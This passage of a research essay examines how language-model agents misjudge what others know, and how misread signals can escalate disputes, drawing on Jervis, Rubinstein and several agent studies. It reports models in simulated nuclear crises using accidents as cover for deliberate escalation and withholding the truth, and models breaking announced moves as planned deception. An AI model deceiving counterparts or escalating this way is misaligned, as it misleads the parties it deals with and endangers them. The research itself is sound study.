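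Longer reasoning greatly helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 but hurt GLM-4.7-Flash, whose leak of foreign speech rose from 63 to 89 points when it reasoned first. In one case, GLM-4.7-Flash wrote that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand" but still had the character reveal where the wallet was.

Zhang also had models list what the character could perceive and understand before answering. This reduced the leak by 65 percent on average. Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.8-27B and two other models wrote accurate lists and then leaked almost nothing. But in the foreign-speech cases, GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91 percent of its lists and Qwen3.5-9B in 53 percent. So writing a list was enough to make some models use knowledge they already had, whereas others made their mistakes in the list itself.

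### Examples, scratchpads and more reasoning for sub-agent instructions

Sun and colleagues tried similar aids on models writing instructions for sub-agents, with much less success. They gave three smaller models one or two worked examples from unrelated scenarios. One example raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate by 80 percentage points on ten scenarios with two sub-agents and by 30 points on ten with three, but made little or no difference with five sub-agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini didn't pass any scenario with or without examples, and both gave sub-agents more unneeded material when they had one example. The example contained nothing about what the new sub-agents knew, so Gemini could apparently divide the information for a small team but needed to see what a good division looked like.

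As described earlier, a hidden scratchpad for working out what each sub-agent needed did not raise any model's pass rate, but it did change how often the models passed on the distractor, the piece of prompt-writing advice that no sub-agent needs. The rate fell from 42.7 to 0.9 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but rose from 17.3 to 40.9 percent for Haiku 4.5 and from 44.5 to 83.6 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. One possible reason for the increases, suggested by the role-play lists, is that writing down a wrong answer makes a model more likely to act on it. Sun and colleagues do not report how accurate the scratchpads were.

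They also varied reasoning effort on 30 scenarios. GPT-5.5 passed 53 percent of them at low effort, 63 percent at medium and 53 percent at high, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 0, 17 and 7 percent. These differences amount to only a handful of scenarios, but there is no sign that more reasoning reliably leads a model to consider what the sub-agent needs. Both models forwarded the distractor more often at high effort than at medium.

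### Help for the listener

A listener can try to make up for a poor message. In the block-building task, VanderHoeven and colleagues told some builders to take each instruction at face value and others to consider which director had been most informative and whether anything was false, off-topic or unclear. Some builders also had an exploration tool, which interpreted each director's instruction and estimated how far the resulting move would advance the structure. The table shows teams' progress on the structure over 20 turns, in percentage points, with GPT-4.1-mini in every role.

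| Builder's instructions | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| Take messages at face value | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Consider how informative, true, relevant and clear they are | −0.1 | 8.7 |

The advice to think about the speakers helped only when combined with the tool, and that effect only just reached statistical significance. When the newer GPT-5.4-mini gave the instructions, the advice made no clear difference, perhaps because those messages needed less interpretation. The tool helped more consistently. VanderHoeven and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning about what the directors meant, but the tool's estimates may also have given the builder information about the target that no director had provided. The gain of 8.7 points is still far below the 62.4 that a fully informed builder gained alone, since a listener can recover only so much from a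 wrong or incomplete message.

They also trained the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B to give instructions like those that builders had acted on. In a sample of ten games, one training method raised the accuracy of the model's descriptions from 57 to 96 percent as scored by one judge model, and from 54 to 79 percent as scored by another. But this kind of training often made the teams build less. Accurate descriptions evidently aren't enough if the pair can't turn them into the right sequence of moves.

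### Asking, sharing and checking each move

An agent that can ask questions does not have to rely on its partner to guess what information it needs. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, separated asking for information from sharing it. Two agents sat on opposite sides of a simulated table and sorted objects into four bins. Each agent had only some of the rules, such as that two objects belonged in the same bin, and did not know which rules the other had. On each turn, an agent could move an object or, depending on the condition, share a rule or ask about an object.

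The researchers trained small open models on example solutions and tested them on 300 new games. They also tried a verifier, a program that needed no training. The agent proposed four actions, and the verifier chose the first one that was physically possible, did not repeat information already shared, and fitted the rules the agent knew or could infer. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with written reasoning:

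| What both agents could do | Games solved | Games solved with verifier | Redundant share of the rules sent, without verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share and ask | 59% | 89% | 60% |
| Ask, and share only when asked | 57% | 83% | 1% |
| Share but not ask | 37% | 65% | 79% |
| Neither | 38% | 54% | |

Agents that could share but not ask did badly even though they talked a lot. They kept sending rules their partner already had, the opposite of what an agent would do if it assumed its partner knew everything. Once the partner had to ask first, almost none of the sharing was redundant. The sender learns what its partner needs from the question, so it doesn't have to work it out.

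Two agents can also deadlock when one must be asked before it can share information. Peng and colleagues paired an agent that could share but not ask with one that could share only when asked. The pair solved just 41 percent of games, even with the verifier. The second agent could not share its rules because its partner had no way to request them, so this failure could occur even if neither agent was wrong about the other.

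The verifier's gains of 10 to 40 points across models and conditions probably came mostly from better logic rather than better perspective-taking. Among agents that could both share and ask, the proportion of moves that showed a misunderstanding of the rules fell from 38 to 20 percent. Redundant sharing fell too, but 39 percent of the rules these agents sent were still redundant.

Success in this game is also a poor measure of how well agents communicate. Without written reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B solved 85 percent of games when it could neither share information nor ask for it, mostly by guessing and trying again. In 360 games with 30 human partners, agents that could not communicate succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for agents that could share and ask, and took about as many steps. But the agents that could not communicate made nearly twice as many rejected placements,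 and people found them the most confusing.

### What each remedy costs

Instructing the writer takes the least computation of the options, since the requirements fit in one short message and needed no extra model call. Replies written with the requirements also contained fewer errors and omissions. But 43 percent of them still failed, and one model, MiniMax M3, did slightly worse with the requirements than without them. Instructions can also make a writer too cautious. Zhang's rule about what a character could know made models 9 points less likely to mention things the character *had* perceived.

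A check from the reader's position works better on written reports, but it requires another model call for every reply. A checker given only what the user has seen can flag "R07" but can't supply the paper's title. The rewriter could, because it had the whole work record. If another company runs the rewriter, that company receives all the tool outputs and notes. Developers can avoid this by running an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro on their own machines. Sampling 16 replies would cost much more, and the 97 percent figure assumes that a checker then picks a usable one.

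Changing who sees what had the largest effect but is also the hardest change to apply to a working agent. Zhang's filter stopped the leak completely, while characters still reported nearly everything they were entitled to know. Removing hidden events altogether also stopped it, but characters then mentioned what they could still observe, such as someone sending a message, in only 32 percent of replies, compared with 100 percent under the filter. The filter depends on an accurate record of what each character can perceive. When models did the filtering, they removed too much, and the use of permitted private messages fell by 41 points. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even for a character who understood Japanese.

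An agent writing a report also needs its private context to know what it found. In the closest equivalent in Jiang and colleagues' study, the writer saw only the shared record and a list of results, and 49 percent of its replies failed. The agent had written that list in the middle of its work, so the list probably included its private labels. Filtering the context does not remove the problem if the filter passes on a label such as "R07" as a result.

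Developers can instead show the reader everything. That worked in the hidden-profile experiment, where each agent had only a few short facts to disclose. In the hand-off experiments, full logs made prompts much longer, and a weaker model's history could hold back a stronger successor. Agents can also pass on extra material from their context. When Sun and colleagues put three distractors into a scenario instead of one, six models passed on more unneeded items, an average of 1.2 per scenario.

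Sharing everything also reveals confidential information, such as a buyer's price limit or a reviewer's private tests. In such cases, letting the other side ask for information is safer and takes less effort, since the agent can answer a question about the delivery date but refuse one about the price limit. However, the other side has to realize there is something to ask about.

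## From a misjudged audience to a misread signal and escalation

A person who reads "R07" in a report can at least see that something needs explaining. But someone affected by an unexplained action can supply their own reason for it, and may assume hostility.

Suppose agent A buys parts for a manufacturer and agent B sells them for a supplier. A's security software warns that someone may have broken into the supplier's ordering system, so A suspends all its orders. B can't see the warning, which is in A's tool outputs. B sees a regular customer stop buying in the middle of a contract, suspects a ploy to force down the price, and halts deliveries. A assumes B knows about the break-in because it happened in B's own system. A therefore can't think of an innocent reason for the halt and concludes that the supplier is acting in bad faith.

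B was wrong only because it lacked information. The dispute continues because A wrongly assumes that B knew about the warning. If A had realized that B didn't know, it could have recognized the halt as a reaction to its own suspension and explained itself.

### Governments that thought their reasons were obvious

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how governments get into disputes like this. He proposed that misunderstanding is likely when the sender of a message has different concerns and information in mind than the receiver, and that each side often assumes the other shares its background.

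Ten days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, officials in Washington warned General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action". They meant an attack from outside, but Short thought they meant sabotage. The officials also made an error of over-attribution. They had read intercepted Japanese messages that pointed to a possible surprise attack, and they wrongly believed Short had received them too.

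A second case comes from the first 18 months of the Second World War, when Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to limit what they bombed. Each side knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly thought these were just as clear to the other. Jervis, drawing on a study by George Quester, gives this as one reason the limits broke down. Another was that neither side could bomb as accurately as it thought.

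People who have spent a long time on a decision are especially likely to expect their message about it to be clear, because they already know what to look for. Jiang and colleagues found a higher rate of unusable replies after several tool-calling turns, which would fit this, although habit could also explain it.

According to Jervis, people also tend to attribute an unwelcome response to the other side's own motives, even when it is a reaction to something they did themselves. If they aren't hiding their intentions, they tend to assume that others see those intentions accurately. American officials who knew about the secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union could make better sense of some Soviet statements than colleagues who didn't. But Jervis suggests that they may also have misread some messages because they wrongly believed that the sender knew about the flights. A makes the same mistake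 when it treats the halted deliveries as the act of a supplier that knows about the break-in.

Jervis did not attribute every misreading to bias. Evidence about another government's intentions usually supports several interpretations, and suspicion can be sensible if trusting an enemy would do more harm than starting a needless quarrel.

### How sure A has to be

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, shows how much depends on A's confidence that B knew the reason. The numbers in this example are invented. B starts out thinking there is a 0.1 probability that A is hostile, and expects A to suspend its orders with these probabilities:

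| A's situation | Probability of a suspension |
|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.8 |
| Benign, with no reason that B knows of | 0.05 |
| Benign, with a reason that B knows of | 0.8 |

If B knows of no reason, the probability that A is hostile after a suspension is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

If B knows about the security warning, it is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.10

So the suspension is evidence about A's intentions only if B doesn't know about the warning, in which case B has good grounds for suspicion. If the probability that A is hostile is 0.64, B does better to retaliate unless a needless quarrel would be more than about 1.8 times as harmful as leaving real hostility unanswered.

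A also starts with a 0.1 probability that B is hostile. It expects retaliation with probability 0.9 if B is hostile or doesn't know the reason, and 0.05 if B is benign and knows it. Let *q* be A's probability, before the retaliation, that B knew. Then the probability that B is hostile, given that it retaliated, is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9 × (0.05*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*)))

| How sure A was that B knew (*q*) | A's probability that B is hostile | A's probability that B did not know |
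|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

A judges that B is probably hostile only if A was more than about 94 percent sure that B knew. If A had even modest doubt, the retaliation helps correct the mistake. If A was 90 percent sure, for example, it should raise its probability that B did not know from 10 to 43 percent, which is ample reason to check. If A was certain, it can't learn from anything B does that B did not know. An agent that never considers whether B knew is in much the same position, even if it would have answered sensibly if asked directly.

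The 94 percent threshold depends on how much A initially trusted B. If A had started with a 0.3 probability that B was hostile, A would have needed to be only about 60 percent sure that B knew. The dispute can also escalate. If A answers the halt with another act that B cannot explain, and B applies the same probabilities again, B's estimate rises from 0.64 to 0.97. B has in effect counted the security warning twice, because the warning prompted both acts.

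One message explaining the suspension would bring B's estimate back down to 0.10 if B could verify it. An explanation that B can't verify helps less, because a hostile buyer might invent the same story. If a benign A always explains itself and a hostile A would offer this excuse half the time, the message lowers B's estimate only from 0.64 to 0.47. If a hostile A would always offer it, the estimate stays at 0.64. A may also become more confident that B knows the reason after explaining it, and so be less forgiving if B retaliates anyway.

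### Acting without common knowledge

Even when an explanation arrives, its sender may not know that it did. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that this uncertainty can matter a great deal to perfectly rational players. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose between a safe action and a joint action. Conditions are bad with probability 0.51, in which case both should play safe, and good with probability 0.49, in which case both would gain from the joint action. But a player who takes the joint action alone loses more than she could have gained.

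Only Lizzi learns what the conditions are. If they are good, her computer sends Joanna a message. Joanna's computer automatically confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops.

If Joanna receives nothing, either Lizzi's computer sent nothing (probability 0.51) or its message got lost (probability 0.49ε). If ε is 0.01, the first explanation is 99 percent likely, so Joanna plays safe.

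Now suppose conditions are good but Lizzi receives no confirmation. Either her message got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that Joanna never received the message is therefore

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε)

This is slightly more than one half. Joanna would then play safe, so Lizzi plays safe too, because she could lose more than she could gain. If Joanna did receive the message but got no reply to her confirmation, she can reason the same way about Lizzi. The argument repeats for any number of confirmations, so the two never take the joint action, even when both know that conditions are good. Rubinstein concludes that a long but finite chain of "she knows that I know" can be very different from common knowledge. A later paper, *Faulty Communication*, finds that the result still holds with more realistic message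 timing and with more than two players.

Lizzi holds back because a message she sent may not have arrived, whereas A is sure that B knows about a warning that A never passed on. Assuming that a single message arrived is often a good rule. If Lizzi and Joanna ignored the confirmations and relied on the first message, they would succeed 99 percent of the time in good conditions.

Language models do not seem to get stuck the way Lizzi and Joanna do. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested groups of four in a Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone gains by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone loses out. Letting each player send one word raised coordination from 0 to 96.7 percent.

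The buyer and the supplier could still run into trouble if both knew the reason for the suspension but one doubted that the other knew it. If B had read about the break-in but A wasn't sure of that, A might expect B to halt deliveries, and might cancel the contract before B had done anything.

### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

Simulated international crises are the closest experiments to the dispute between A and B. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which eight agents each ran a country for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. All the models escalated at first, even when the scenario began without an invasion or cyberattack. Escalation alone does not show that any agent misread a signal.

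In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) designed a game in which an escalation could have an innocent cause that the opponent couldn't see. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players chose a public signal and an action at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. If a player chose to announce that it was considering nuclear weapons, or chose anything more severe, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the software would replace the action with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only that player learned that the change was an accident, while the opponent just saw the more severe action.

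Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in total. The prompts invited players to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a "consistent escalation bias". The simulation therefore reproduced the start of the dispute between A and B, in which one side takes the other's act as hostile because it can't see the innocent cause. Payne does not report how often an accident led the opponent to escalate in return.

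In Payne's view, the opponents committed the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances. That may be too harsh. At the middle and upper levels of the scale, Claude went beyond its announced intention 60 to 70 percent of the time, often as a deliberate strategy, so an opponent had good reason to suspect intent. The game also recorded each side's largest departures from its signals, which would have included any big enough accident, and labeled them "significant past deceptions".

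Jervis thought that governments generally see others as more hostile than they are. The models in Payne's games did not all show this bias. Gemini overestimated how far its opponents would escalate, GPT-5.2 underestimated it, and Claude was close to right on average.

#### What the players thought their opponents knew

A's mistake requires a player that has had an accident to believe that its opponent knows it was one. The private reasoning Payne quotes mostly shows the opposite. Claude noted that its opponents "don't know" an escalation was accidental and planned to use this as cover for a deliberate one. Gemini expected its accident to make the opponent think it more reckless than it was, and GPT-5.2 made a similar calculation. These players knew what information their opponents lacked and deliberately withheld it.

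Claude's worry that an accident "may have revealed my reluctance to intentionally escalate" is harder to classify. The accident could reveal that reluctance only if the opponent could tell it was an accident, so the remark might be a small case of the illusion of transparency. Claude may also have been thinking of how it behaved on the following turns.

The game made the right answer easy to find. The player received a private notice and was asked whether to tell the opponent, which implied that the opponent didn't know. Models usually do well when their instructions state who knows what, as they also did in the grocery negotiations. A gets no such hint about the security warning, so Payne's results are weak evidence of what an agent would assume in A's place.

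### Repeated games with noise and messages

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested how an agent responds to a hostile move that its opponent never chose. In a repeated game, two agents each chose a number every round, and lower numbers were more cooperative. In round 6, the software set the opponent's number to 5.625, and the other agent retaliated by choosing 5.0. In round 7, the software lowered the opponent's number to 2.5, and the agent returned to 3.75.

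This single demonstration shows that an agent can punish a move caused by noise, and that a conciliatory move can end the punishment. It can't show how the opponent would have interpreted the retaliation, because the software also chose the opponent's next move. The quick recovery may be unusual. According to *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), earlier research found that trust is hard to restore after a betrayal, among both people and language models.

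Agents can misread a message even when it arrives intact. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models announce their moves before making them in six games. Some models treated announcements as binding, and others treated them as carrying no commitment. When models with different conventions played together, some earned more than others from the first round, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. Each model may have assumed that its convention was the only one, like the two maze agents that ordered coordinates differently. But many of the broken announcements were deliberate. In the games with the most deception, over 90 percent of the moves that broke an announcement were already in the agent's private plan.

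In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), agents fought even though they had no signal to misread. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing. Each did best by attacking a passive opponent, but both did better if neither attacked than if both did. Four models played 80 games in each condition. War ended 65 percent of the ordinary games and 42.5 percent of those in which agents could post public messages.

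This result is doubtful evidence that explaining oneself prevents wars, because nearly all the wars in both conditions began in the first period, and agents could read each other's messages only from the second. What the other agent had written can therefore explain little of the difference. Perhaps agents were more willing to hold back when they knew they would be able to talk. The game also can't test how A reads B's response, since any attack ends the game immediately.

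### Has anyone observed the whole chain?

None of these experiments shows the full sequence. Payne's games come closest, since they include an act with a hidden innocent cause and an opponent that takes the act as hostile. They lack a player that wrongly believes its opponent knew the cause and therefore reads the opponent's response as hostility. Some of the agents described earlier did write as if a partner could see what they saw, but they were cooperating on a puzzle and had nothing to retaliate for. The seller in the failed negotiation between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.1 might have seemed indignant, but it was bluffing.

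Incidents between deployed agents could provide the missing case, but a limited search found no report of one agent retaliating against another for an act whose innocent cause was hidden. Companies would have little reason to publish such a dispute and might not recognize one in their logs.

Abbaschian offers a constructed scenario instead. A head of state asks an AI assistant to draft a letter to a defense ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out, because the difference seems obvious. The assistant chooses the more serious reading and doesn't mention that it had a choice. The ministry's assistant then mistakes the letter, which was a query, for an order. Finally, the minister reads a summary with no hedging and infers that the matter is urgent, although the assistant may have dropped the hedging when it condensed the letter.

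In this scenario, a person makes the original mistake about what the recipient knows, and the agents pass it on. All four parties are on the same side. The scenario could explain how a government comes to do something that a rival sees as hostile, but it stops before the rival responds. It is alarming because nobody along the way asks a question. In ordinary conversation, people stop to clear up a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, according to research that Abbaschian cites.

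### Could the agents just ask, or share their logs?

Either agent could end the dispute over the parts with one question. B could ask why the orders had stopped, or A could ask why the deliveries had. But an agent that already has an explanation may see no reason to ask. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an agent that receives an ambiguous message may invent the missing details. Some training methods encourage agents to answer instead of asking, which would make this worse.

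The success of one-word messages in the Stag Hunt suggests that talking helps a lot when everyone wants the same outcome. In a conflict, an agent may prefer to keep the other side guessing. Payne's players could have explained their accidents in public statements, but their reasoning suggests that some saw an advantage in silence. So we probably can't assume that rivals will explain themselves just because they can. The objection has more force for trading partners such as A and B, who have more to gain from an explanation.

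Sharing logs would remove the need to ask the right question, but how practical this is depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every agent, systems in which several organizations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. In the first kind, the organization could give all its agents access to the same logs. In the other two, no single organization can do this, and a manufacturer, for example, may not want its supplier to read its security alerts.

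A could share only the relevant warning, but it would first have to realize that B hadn't seen it. If A assumes that B has read everything it can open, a shared log can even lead A to overestimate what B knows.

### Other causes of escalation

Most of the escalation in these simulations has simpler explanations than a misjudged audience. In Payne's games, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, so escalating was often a good way to win. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 also escalated more under deadlines, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Twice, it reached all-out nuclear war only because the software generated an accident that pushed a less extreme choice to the top of the scale, which didn't require any player to misread a signal.

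In Chupilkin's games, adding a third agent raised the share of wars from 65 to 81 percent, and telling agents there would be exactly ten periods raised it to 100 percent. *The Memory Curse* (2026) links the loss of cooperation in repeated games to agents remembering more of the past. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) found that several models took advantage of an opponent's slow replies without being told to.

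Historians also find it hard to establish that a misperception occurred and that it made a difference. Levy (1983) stresses this difficulty in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, although he lists conflict spirals among the ways misperception can lead to war.

Simulations have an advantage here because an experimenter can rerun the same moment with one thing changed. In a game like Payne's, the experimenter could save the state just after an accident and continue it in two versions, one where the opponent receives a notice that the escalation was accidental and one where it doesn't. The player that had the accident would have to work out from a delivery log whether the opponent got the notice. A separate copy of that player would estimate how likely it is that the opponent knows the escalation was accidental. The opponent would then follow the same script in both versions and retaliate,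 and the copy would state how hostile the opponent seems.

If players over-attribute knowledge to their opponents, those whose opponents received no notice should still say that the opponent probably knows, and the surer they are, the more hostile they should judge the retaliation. The rules, the deadline and the retaliation would be the same in both versions, so they could not explain a difference in the results. To test whether the belief causes the hostile reading, the experimenter could tell half of these players that the opponent never got the notice and see whether they then judge the same retaliation less harshly.
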